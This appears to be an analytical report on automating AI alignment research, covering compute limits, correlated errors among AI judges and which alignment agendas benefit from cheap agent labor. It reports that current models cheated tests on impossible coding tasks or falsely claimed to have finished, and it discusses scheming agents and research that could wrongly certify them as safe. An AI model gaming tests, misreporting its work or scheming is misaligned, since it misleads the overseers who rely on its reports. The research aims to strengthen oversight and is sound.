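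Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate the strength of the whole feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. With compute and human labor held fixed, progress would accelerate if each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model capability raised research productivity by at least 15%. They get a rough figure of 9% by spreading the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They think the fourfold figure is too high, which would put the true value below 9%, though they expect that value to be rising.

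If the loop is as weak as the 9% figure suggests, AI research labor will keep getting better mainly because companies keep buying compute. The paper doesn't rule out a stronger loop. In a July note on it for METR (2026), two of its authors wrote that they did not find overwhelming evidence for any single bottleneck.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labor and compute, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey would show which input is scarcer now, but it would barely help estimate σ, because the expected answers for a doubling are similar across values of σ. Asking about ten times the labor would distinguish those values better (a 1.8-fold speedup at σ = 0.5 and 4.3-fold at σ = 2), although managers have less experience with increases that large.

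### Smaller tests or more tests

Agents can raise or lower the compute an agenda needs. If they design tests half the size, each agenda in the example needs 10,000 GPU-hours and the laboratory has enough compute for 40. If they also run three times as many tests, each agenda needs 30,000 GPU-hours and the laboratory can run only 13.

Careful design is cheap, because at the August study's price of about $4 an hour for an agent and a rental price of about $3.50 for a GPU-hour, an hour of planning pays for itself if it saves two GPU-hours. But agents don't reliably plan this way, as the rushed training runs in Anthropic's April study showed. *ComputeWise* (2026) gave research tasks to agents built on eight leading models, using a simulated GPU that replays recorded runs. Without help, the agents spent only 52% of their GPU time on work needed for the answer. If agents in the example wasted compute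 at that rate, removing all the waste would leave enough for 38 agendas instead of 20. Some of the waste-reduction methods in the benchmark freed up to 57 GPU-hours in a run that cost less than $15 in model use.

Agents can work around the clock, so spare labor becomes demand for compute unless someone sets a budget. *Athanor* (2026) describes a four-day campaign in which agents researched post-training, the later stages of model training. GPUs spent less than 1% of their hours idle while waiting for an agent, far less than if people had been running the jobs overnight, though a busy GPU isn't necessarily doing useful work. The jobs used 3,086 GPU-hours, costing about $10,800, and the agents' own model use made up 9% of the total bill. At that pace, one agenda's yearly allowance in the example would run out in 26 days.

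*TasteVal* (2026) tests judgment about experiments by giving an AI researcher 120 hours to work but only 40 GPU-hours, so its one GPU must sit idle for two thirds of the time. The main challenge is therefore to use the compute well. A laboratory could set the same limit for every new agenda, and one agenda's 20,000 GPU-hours would cover 500 such trials.

Extra agents on one problem bring diminishing returns, as extra attempts did in the August study. *AIRA_2* (2026) predicts the performance of research agents with a formula that uses the logarithms of the number of agents and the running time. The formula assumes diminishing returns, so it is not independent evidence for them.

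Agents also use compute themselves. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Over 250 working days, that comes to $150,000, enough to rent about 43,000 GPU-hours, or twice what an agenda in the example receives. The dollar figure may overstate what the agents cost OpenAI to run. Still, Cunningham and colleagues quote the company as reporting in July that internal coding's share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months. A laboratory short of compute therefore has to decide how much to use for agents and how much for their experiments.

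### Agendas that need little compute and agendas that need a lot

The example gives every agenda the same 20,000 GPU-hours, but real needs vary widely. Theory and formal proof need almost no compute beyond what the agents themselves use, and experiments on small models need little. Work on control or interpretability can often use an existing model, so it needs compute to run the model but not to train it. An agenda that changes what a model learns in pre-training, for instance by filtering dangerous material out of the training text, eventually requires training a large model from scratch.

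*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how much compute a thorough answer can take even below that level. The study isn't about alignment, but many alignment agendas will also have to work out how a result changes with scale. It used about 61,000 GPU-hours. Of the first 48,000, only about 1,000 went to pilots, calibration and failed runs, and most of the rest went to 324 systematic comparison runs at around 100 GPU-hours each.

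| Kind of work | GPU-hours | Number that fit in 400,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Theory or formal proof | almost none, apart from agents' own use | no practical limit |
| 150 half-hour training runs on a small model, as in Anthropic's August study | 75 | 5,333 |
| The four-day campaign in *Athanor* | 3,086 | 129 |
| A week-long search on a model of 32 or 72 billion parameters, also from August | 16,000 | 25 |
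| The reinforcement-learning study | 61,000 | 6 |
| One month on 20,000 processors | 14.4 million | 0 |

The last row illustrates a large training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that a million leading processors could support dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, a 2023 model, which implies tens of thousands of processors per run.

Cheap labor makes differences in compute needs matter more. Suppose two agendas would each be worth 100 if they succeeded, and each costs 6 to test. The first spends 5.5 on labor and 0.5 on compute, while the second spends 1 on labor and 5 on compute. Before AI agents, both need better than a 6% chance of success to be worth testing. If labor becomes ten times cheaper, the first costs 1.05 to test and needs only about a 1% chance. The second still costs 5.1, so it needs about a 5% chance.

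Scarce compute therefore leads a laboratory to favour many agendas that each need little compute. This increases the number of agendas more than their breadth. Twenty agendas that rely on small models all depend on the assumption that what holds for a small model also holds for a large one. Replacing one compute-heavy agenda with six light ones could reduce breadth if the heavy one was the only agenda that did not depend on that assumption.

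Forethought argues that researchers can avoid the compute bottleneck in AI progress by taking whichever route makes the best use of abundant labor, since only one route needs to work. This argument is weaker for alignment, because a proof about an idealised system can't replace a finding about how pre-training shapes a real model's goals. A laboratory that takes only the routes that need little compute may therefore leave the important question unanswered.

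### Why small experiments may not settle an agenda

Some ideas work well only at scale. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which brings large gains when training compute is high but fairly small ones when it is low. A team that had tested it only on small models might have dropped it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for pre-training 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale, so small experiments would miss part of the progress.

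Small experiments can mislead alignment researchers in two ways. A fix that works on a small model may not help a large one, as when an April method from Anthropic's agents gave no clear gain on a production model. A small model may also lack the problem altogether. Researchers can't test a method for detecting hidden plans on a model too weak to make them, unless they build in the behaviour artificially and accept that it may look different when it arises naturally.

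Whitfill and Wu include this uncertainty in their model as a multiplier, the number of small experiments that a company can run in place of one at full size. The multiplier doesn't affect their estimate of σ, but it has a large effect on breadth. Suppose a full-scale test takes the 14.4 million GPU-hours in the table. If researchers can trust results at a thousandth of that scale, one test takes 14,400 GPU-hours, and the example laboratory has enough compute to test each of 27 agendas once. If they need a hundredth of full scale, it can test only two agendas, and if they need a tenth, it can't test any.

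The laboratory can save compute by testing many agendas on small models and confirming only the promising ones on larger models. Suppose a small test takes 2,000 GPU-hours and a confirmation takes 60,000, about as much as the reinforcement-learning study. If 5% of agendas work, and the small test passes 90% of those and 10% of the rest, about 14% go on to confirmation. Each agenda then uses 10,400 GPU-hours on average, so the laboratory can screen 38 agendas this way. Confirmation uses about 80% of the compute.

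At that point, if agents cut the small test to 200 GPU-hours, the number of agendas rises only from 38 to 46. A stricter small test that passes 2% of the failures instead of 10% raises it to 68. So when compute is scarce, the best use of spare research labor is probably to reduce false positives in early tests, for example by repeating them on several model sizes to see whether the effect grows or fades.

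Forethought gives two arguments against the need for large experiments. First, researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller ones. Second, algorithmic progress did not slow over the past ten years, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of compute.

The second argument is strong for capabilities research, where every large training run shows within weeks whether the extrapolation held. Alignment researchers get no such correction if a large model behaves well in tests for the wrong reasons. The history is therefore much stronger support for small experiments on agendas such as jailbreak resistance, where failures can be measured, than for small experiments on deception.

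Only a few organisations can test whether an innovation holds at the largest scale because, as Ho and Whitfill point out, the test requires enough compute for a training run of that size. Independent groups can start an agenda that depends on scale, but they need a large company's help to finish it.

### How much compute alignment gets

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for alignment in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team working on how to align systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led the team, and both left in May 2024. Leike wrote at the time that his team had been struggling for compute, and OpenAI disbanded it. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to the promised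 share.

Anthropic measured that around 6% of its research compute went to safety in one sample week in July 2026. That share covers all safety work, so the part that went to alignment is smaller, and one week may not be typical. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, puts Anthropic's spending on research and training compute at $4.1 billion in 2025. If the 6% share had applied that year, safety would have received about $250 million, enough to rent around 70 million GPU-hours. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because it combines a 2026 share with a 2025 budget, and the budget has since grown. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's compute spending, including what it spends on serving customers, is rising fourfold a year.

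Seventy million GPU-hours would cover 3,500 agendas of the size in the example, far more than anyone could judge, but only four training runs of 14.4 million GPU-hours each. Compute therefore limits how many compute-heavy agendas a company of this size can pursue, while the number of smaller ones depends on how many it can judge. The example laboratory is closer in size to a small independent group, and its 400,000 GPU-hours would cost about $1.4 million to rent.

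There is little public data for other companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025, and that research and development used about half of the 2025 total. These estimates don't show how much of the research and development compute went to alignment.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) rates data on how companies allocate compute as highly sensitive, because they reveal a company's resources and productivity to its competitors. In 2024, many leading companies stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute. Publication counts are a poor substitute for these data. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* tried to estimate the safety share from public output, and a commenter objected that companies publish little of their work on leading language models. Publication counts are also a poor guide to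 compute, since a theory paper counts the same as a paper reporting a large training run.

Governments have started to supply some compute. The Alignment Project, a grant programme that the UK AI Security Institute announced in 2025, offered researchers up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. At the rental price above, that would buy about 1.9 million GPU-hours, nearly five times the example laboratory's yearly supply. It could support close to a hundred agendas of 20,000 GPU-hours each, or about 30 studies as large as the one on reinforcement learning, but it would cover less than a seventh of one large training run. Public funding on this scale can add agendas outside the companies if they need little compute, but compute-intensive agendas still depend on what a few companies set aside.

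## Whether many agendas run by similar AI systems are independent bets

Even a laboratory with enough labor, judgment and compute for 15 agendas gains little from running them all if they would all fail for the same reason. In the search model, 15 agendas with a 5% chance each had a 54% chance of at least one success, but that figure assumes the agendas are independent.

Suppose instead that all 15 can work only if small models are a good guide to large ones. If that assumption has a 21% chance of being true, and each agenda has a 24% chance of working when it is, each agenda still has a 5% chance overall. But the chance that at least one works drops to 20.7%. A hundred such agendas would raise it only to 21%, because none can work if the assumption is false. Six agendas split evenly between three unrelated assumptions of this kind would have a better chance, 24%.

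### The effective number of bets

Statisticians have a standard way to measure how much correlation reduces the value of extra observations. If n measurements have an average correlation of r, the variance of their mean is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be if they were independent. Dividing n by this factor gives the effective number:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish, who used it for surveys, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. If r is 0, the effective number is n, and if r is 1, it is 1. At r = 0.2, 10 agendas count as 3.6 and 100 count as 4.8. The effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 5 in this case.

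Having fewer agendas also does less harm when they are correlated. At r = 0.2, going from 15 agendas to 7 reduces the example laboratory's effective number only from 3.9 to 3.2.

The formula describes the variance of an average, so it is only a rough guide to the chance that at least one agenda works. The 15 agendas that depend on small models have a correlation of 0.2, so the formula treats them as 3.9 independent agendas. That many independent agendas would have an 18% chance of at least one success, close to the true 20%. But when successes are rare, agendas can share a serious risk even if their correlation is low. If the shared assumption had a 50% chance of being true, and each agenda then had a 10% chance of success, the correlation would be only about 0.05, but even 100 agendas would have at most a 50% chance of at least one success.

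Even agendas that share no assumption can fail together if the researchers, human or AI, make the same mistakes in all of them.

### The case that automated research hides shared errors

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that automated alignment research could persuade people that a dangerous system is safe, even if no AI agent is trying to deceive them. It considers a plan in which people build agents for empirical alignment work and confirm that they are not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Each generation of agents then studies how to align the next, and people hand over more of the research as the agents improve.

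The plan has to produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation isn't scheming. This could be a formal report or one person's judgment. For deployment to be safe, the estimate has to show a low risk and be calibrated, so that claims rated 99% likely are true about 99% of the time.

Such an assessment involves fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, but deciding what an honesty test implies about a much more capable system is harder. Researchers can't safely test that system where it could do serious harm, so they measure stand-ins and judge how informative they are. They then have to combine many pieces of evidence whose uncertainties are correlated.

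Scientists have often corrected their own errors of judgment. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium, the aether, and physicists later abandoned the idea after experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on such a correction, because developers might deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error.

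People make undetected errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that errors in automated research will be harder to spot. Developers train agents to win human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones that reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test" and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it. Because agents share weights, training data and training methods, they are more likely to make the same errors. They also produce much more research, so there are more places where correlations could go unnoticed, and reviewers have less time to look for them. Finally, solutions for very capable systems may depend on arguments that no person can follow.

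For current models, the paper reports that on coding tasks designed to be impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These results show that agents produce failures that look like successes, but not that reviewers miss them. The paper acknowledges that many such errors are easy to catch today.

Even correct papers can add up to a wrong assessment. The paper gives the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. All ten might assume that a language model behaves as it does because it has taken on one of the characters it learned in training. If that is the wrong way to understand the agent, the evidence from all ten fails for the same reason.

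Treating papers that share a framework as independent can cause a very large error. Suppose that the agent is as likely to be scheming as not, and that each paper has a 90% chance of good results if the agent is safe and a 30% chance if it is scheming. Ten good results from independent papers would leave about a 1 in 59,000 chance of scheming. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the papers' shared framework is wrong, in which case each paper has a 90% chance of good results whether or not the agent is scheming. The same ten results would then leave about a 9% chance of scheming, and good results from a hundred more papers that use the framework would barely lower it.

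Measuring r would detect only some of these links. Groups of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them are correlated. Correlations can also change suddenly. For example, some papers assume that a model can't manipulate its own training, and they would all lose their value at once if a new model learned to do it.

The paper also lists steering a body of research among the tasks that are hard to supervise. This steering includes judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. A laboratory therefore can't assume that its senior staff will notice when its agendas have come to depend on one idea.

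Bowkis and colleagues argue from the structure of the problem and don't measure how correlated AI research is. They write only that shared weights and data "may" make it more correlated than human research, though human researchers also share methods and biases.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the earliest of the large measurements, examined how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%.

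Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even when their companies and architectures differed. Kim and colleagues point out that good models may converge on certain wrong answers because those are closer to the truth.

These agreement rates can't be used in the formula for the effective number, but later studies of AI judges calculated the correlation it requires. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, using 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had already labelled. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

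All nine AI judges were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the AI judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. On the three datasets that Kohli tested, differences in difficulty between pairs explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Kohli estimates that panels of ten human labellers were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, roughly twice the figure for the AI panels.

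Newer models are more accurate and share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI models judge which of two responses was better. They made ten judges from five small open models, each used with two styles of prompt, and the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.21. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

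| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number | Most that any number of similar judges could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The number of independent votes a panel of AI models provides depends on how it is measured. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models counted as about two votes when each answer was scored as right or wrong. Compared with the full spread of human answers, the panel counted as between 2.3 and 6.5 people, depending on the task and the statistic.

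Forecasting is closer to research judgment, because the answer isn't known when the forecaster makes the estimate. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions that had since been settled. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 he cites as typical for human forecasters. The 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so any two forecasters on the same question share part of their error, even if they reason differently.

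None of these studies covers alignment research, and their questions are much shorter than a research project. Their results apply most directly to AI reviewers. A laboratory that has three leading models check every agenda probably gets much less information than three independent reviewers would provide.

### Similar ideas from different models

If AI systems also help choose the agendas, the range of their ideas matters too. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) measured how spread out ideas from AI agents and human papers were in the same research areas. The AI ideas scored 0.554 and the human papers 0.599. Comparing ideas from different language models with each other gave 0.570, so mixing models closed only about a third of the gap.

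*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports a similar pattern for new hypotheses from 12 models. Hypotheses from different models were almost as similar to each other as repeated hypotheses from one model. Differences in answer length didn't explain this.

The evidence is mixed. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) collected hypotheses from 26 models and had scientists judge hypotheses that extended their own recent papers. Models without extended reasoning produced a narrow cluster of similar ideas, while reasoning models explored more widely. But no model proposed a null hypothesis (that an effect doesn't exist) without prompting, while people proposed them more freely. This gap could be serious in alignment, where one of the most useful findings may be that a popular method doesn't work.

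*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes agents that carry out whole empirical studies as "methodologically diverse". It notes that researchers had predicted that relying on one model would make analytic choices more alike, but had not directly tested this for such agents. In Anthropic's experiments, agents working on the same alignment failure mostly converged on one training method, so diversity may depend heavily on the task and on whether agents can see each other's scores.

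### Can people correct the shared errors?

A commenter on Leike's January 2026 essay raised the problem of correlated errors, arguing that science is trustworthy because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, and that relying on one model, or a few closely related ones, removes that protection.

Leike agreed that this is a concern. He expects that for a while AI will do more and more of the research but people will still evaluate the important results, which will let them notice shared errors and change the agents' instructions to avoid them. He added that most of the small judgment calls in a project probably don't matter much.

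His reply is strongest for errors that people can recognise. If agents keep using a test that reveals its purpose, a reviewer who notices once can add a rule against it for every copy, which corrects the error in every agenda. Correlation helps here, because twenty human researchers would each have to learn to avoid the error.

However, general changes to a prompt don't make models' errors less alike. When Kohli reworded his instructions or reversed the order of the labels, the average correlation between the models' errors barely changed. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it from 0.39 to 0.46. Kohli didn't test the more targeted corrections Leike has in mind, but those require someone to find an error before writing an instruction against it.

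Leike and Bowkis et al. both expect people to do the most important judging in the early stages, so their positions conflict less than they seem to. Their main disagreement is over how many serious errors people will miss.

### Different model families

The most obvious remedy is to give different agendas to models from different companies, but measurements of how much this helps differ. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 AI judges checked labels for online shopping products, and their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. At those correlations, any number of judges from one family would count as at most 1.9 independent judges, compared with at most 2.9 for judges from different families.

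Kohli found a much smaller difference, with correlations of 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and his three most correlated pairs came from different companies. When he kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number fell to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same difficult items. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models were with each other. Retraining does little to help, since two judges trained from the same base model with different random seeds still had a correlation of almost 0.4.

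Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors more independent. In the same study, the errors of leading and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone, so extra independence is worth little if the added judges are often wrong.

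Li and colleagues made a set of models more independent by starting with the most accurate ones and replacing at most two that largely duplicated the others. This raised their measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and slightly raised accuracy. The replacements individually ranked between 15th and 32nd of the 32 models, so picking only the top-ranked models would have left them out.

A laboratory should therefore choose reviewers by measuring their shared errors, not by company name. Kohli's estimate of the effective number stabilized after about 200 items with known answers. Establishing that many answers in alignment would take 400 hours of judgment, at the two hours per item assumed earlier for testing an AI reviewer.

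### Separate organisations

Different organisations have different staff, funders and ideas of success, so they are less likely to make the same human mistakes, though each has to repeat the start-up work. If they all rely on the same few AI models, they may still share the models' mistakes.

In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants according to a randomly chosen language model. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, only about 0.3% would have been left out. Some of those applicants deserved rejection, so not all of the difference is due to mistakes. But if 20 funders used AI systems to screen alignment proposals, most of them might reject a proposal that one system undervalued.

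People can keep their independence while AI use spreads around them. Spiro compared human forecasts on 179 questions before and after ChatGPT's launch. The human forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but this was because both moved towards the truth, and he found no significant further AI influence. However, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. The forecasters also had little reason to copy the models, which were much worse at forecasting. Junior researchers who rely on AI for literature reviews may be easier to influence.

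### Directions set by people

People could also give each group of agents a different starting assumption. The most relevant evidence for this is Anthropic's April study, in which vague starting directions kept the agents' methods varied, though only within one problem.

Instructions seem to improve individual ideas more than the set as a whole. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that specific briefs and prompting strategies made models' ideas more novel, but ideas from different companies' models remained similar. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), instructions aimed at the group require agents to list up to three technical assumptions that everyone takes for granted, and the agents then get advice on departing from some of them. This could help a laboratory find assumptions it has overlooked, although the agents may all overlook the same one.

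People also narrow the choice of ideas. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, scientists preferred hypotheses that resembled their own and valued likely ideas over novel ones. If one research leader sets every direction, that person's bias may replace the one the agents share. Several people choosing separately would probably spread the risk better, especially if each agenda's sponsor had to name the assumption that, if false, would make it fail. A laboratory could then limit how many agendas rest on the same assumption.

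### Adversarial review

Another remedy is to have reviewers try to prove a result wrong. An AI reviewer will do this poorly if it makes the same mistakes as the researcher. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade others, and each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company, so a laboratory should avoid having a model review work by models from the same company.

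Better ways of combining reviews recover little of the loss from correlation between judges. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and estimating each one's typical errors. The best stable method closed only 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

Bowkis and colleagues consider adversarial review among people and the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing a summary of the group's answers. They think both are probably insufficient because human judgment is limited, but they report no test of either. They also doubt that existing versions of AI debate can produce a safety assessment. Debate breaks a claim into parts that a person can judge, but the assessment requires combining correlated probabilities.

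A proposed experiment would provide better evidence. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help. If several reviewers searched for the same 200 planted errors, the laboratory could also calculate how often they missed the same ones and how many independent reviewers they were equivalent to. The result would cover only the kinds of error that someone had thought to plant, and agents may make others.

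## Which agendas cheap labor speeds up

A laboratory that picks agendas with unrelated assumptions can still end up depending on one agenda if AI agents move it forward much faster than the rest. The example laboratory saved the same share of labor on every agenda, but that share varies a lot among real agendas. Most of the variation comes from whether many agents can work on separate parts at once, whether the work contains problems short enough for an agent to finish, and whether someone can score the results.

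### Parallel and serial work

Work is parallel when people can make progress on different parts without waiting for each other. For example, one control researcher can test a monitor while another tests a restriction. Work is serial when each step depends on the one before, so extra people have nothing useful to do until someone finishes the current step.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of agents in 260 set-ups, giving both the same amount of compute. On financial analysis, which splits into separate pieces, the best kind of team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning game in which each move constrains the next, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. Part of that loss comes from the fixed budget, which left each team member less room to reason. The tasks were also much shorter than a research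 project, so the results are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives two reasons why some AI research must be done in sequence, however many agents a company runs. Experiments contain computations that must wait for earlier ones, so more processors allow more experiments but don't shorten any of them. Agents also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. In his model, the pace of research depends on whichever is scarcer, the supply of researchers or the means of dividing and combining their work. He expects agents to be easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy doesn't need years of training, but says hardly anyone has measured how much easier.

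Some alignment researchers think the field will run short of serial work. They illustrate this with a toy model in which aligning a very capable system takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 come in four 25-year chunks, and adding people to a chunk doesn't speed it up.

With 180 people on the parallel pieces and one person on each serial chunk, the parallel work takes 5 years and the serial work takes 25. A million agents working at human speed would still need 25 years, because only faster thinking within each chunk shortens the serial work.

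| Change | Parallel work | Serial work | Years until both are done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 184 people | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Unlimited agents at human speed | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Agents that think five times as fast | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| The same, if a fifth of all the time is waiting for experiments | 1.8 | 9 | 9 |

In the last row, each serial chunk has 20 years of thinking and 5 years of waiting. Faster thinking cuts the 20 years to 4, but no further increase in thinking speed can bring the total below the 5 years of waiting.

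Under this model, if very capable systems were 26 years away, research that brought them two years closer would leave too little time to finish the serial work, even if it also completed all 900 years of parallel work.

The numbers are invented, and the case for long serial chunks is mostly historical. Some scientific fields seem to have advanced only when a new generation learned the old concepts well enough to see their flaws without becoming attached to them. AI might shorten that cycle, since a new copy doesn't need twenty years of education. But a copy trained on the same papers starts with the same concepts. Trammell writes that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks developers could eventually make teams of agents more varied than teams of people, though today's agent teams are much less varied.

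Trying several approaches in parallel can save some time even on serial work. Suppose a theoretical problem takes between 15 and 35 years depending on the approach, with every length equally likely. A single approach takes 25 years on average, and the fastest of nine independent approaches takes 17. Adding more approaches can't bring the time below 15 years. The savings also depend on the approaches being different, and AI agents tend to converge on similar ones.

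### Short problems and trustworthy scores

Agents finish short tasks more reliably than long ones. At OpenAI's October success rates (46% for tasks of two to four hours, 35% for four to eight), agents working alone would finish about 14 hours of a 30-hour project made up of ten three-hour tasks, but only about 10.5 hours if it were made up of five six-hour tasks. An agenda that can be split into tasks that take an afternoon therefore benefits from agents earlier than one whose smallest useful piece takes a month.

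How long a task takes is separate from whether it can be done in parallel with others. A hundred people can each build a training environment at the same time, but each environment may take weeks. A long proof can consist of many short steps, each of which nobody can start until the previous one is proved.

A score lets agents learn from their own attempts without waiting for a person, and lets a laboratory ignore the attempts that fail. But it can make research look more successful than it is. Some researchers think this happened in interpretability a few years ago, when many newcomers joined and published explanations of, say, 40% to 60% of some behaviour in a model. They usually measured how closely a simplified version reproduced the model's internal activity. Those results were interesting and correct, but the dangerous part of a model's behaviour may lie in the last 1%. The field changed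 course partly because other researchers objected.

Agents could repeat this episode on a much larger scale without any dishonesty. They will probably become good at the empirical part of research before they can judge whether it measures the right thing. If agents produce twenty times as many results and people get no better at telling which ones matter, most of the extra results may be useless.

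### Four agendas compared

| Agenda | Parallel parts | Short problems | Scores | Likely gain from agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training fixes | Many | Many | Yes, for known failures | Large |
| Interpretability | Many | Many | Yes, but they may miss what matters | Large in output, uncertain in understanding |
| Scalable oversight | Some, once someone has divided the problem | Some | For some parts | Moderate |
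| Agent foundations | Few | Few | Mostly for proofs | Small |

Post-training fixes change a model after its main training so that it stops behaving badly in some known way. Anthropic's agents solved this kind of problem in the August study, running half-hour trials in parallel and scoring them on public benchmarks. Such a fix can require little data even for a large model. When Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, its winning fix used only about 2,400 training examples. By comparison, Chen and colleagues estimate that one published training recipe for open models uses roughly 300,000 pairs of responses.

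Even this agenda includes work that has to be done in sequence. Five agents made about 150 attempts in two days, or roughly 30 rounds, and each round could build on earlier results. If a trial took two days instead of half an hour, 30 rounds would take two months. Running all 150 trials at once would take only two days, but the agents would learn nothing from each other. Chen and colleagues expect this problem to grow, because harder failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. They worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

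Interpretability also suits agents in most ways. Separate agents can study separate behaviours, models or layers, and applying an existing tool to a new model is often a short job. Interpretability ranks below post-training fixes in the comparison because its scores measure safety less directly. A fix that lowers the rate of deception in tests has at least reduced something people care about, whereas a better reconstruction of a model's activity helps only if it includes the parts that matter for safety.

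Scalable oversight is harder to place because its parts differ so much. Weak-to-strong training, the subject of Anthropic's April study, has a clear score. But Chen and colleagues cite scalable oversight as an example of work that is hard to supervise, since it is meant for cases that people can't judge. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's alignment work, the speaker describes the default approach as training models on tasks with verifiable answers, then using them on tasks whose answers can't be verified and hoping this works.

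The talk proposes starting from a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, and listing the argument's assumptions. Researchers would turn each assumption into a precise theoretical statement or a clean test that many people could attempt in parallel. Cheap labor would help a good deal with this parallel work. It would help much less with choosing the statements and tests and deciding whether together they support the argument, because those tasks must be done in sequence and need judgment.

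Agent foundations is the theoretical study of what goals, agents and optimisation are. One of its problems is ontology identification, or how to find the things that people care about within an AI system's own picture of the world. Researchers can't easily divide this problem because they don't yet understand it well enough to know what its parts are. They also can't score an attempt, since two theorists may disagree about whether a new definition captures the concept.

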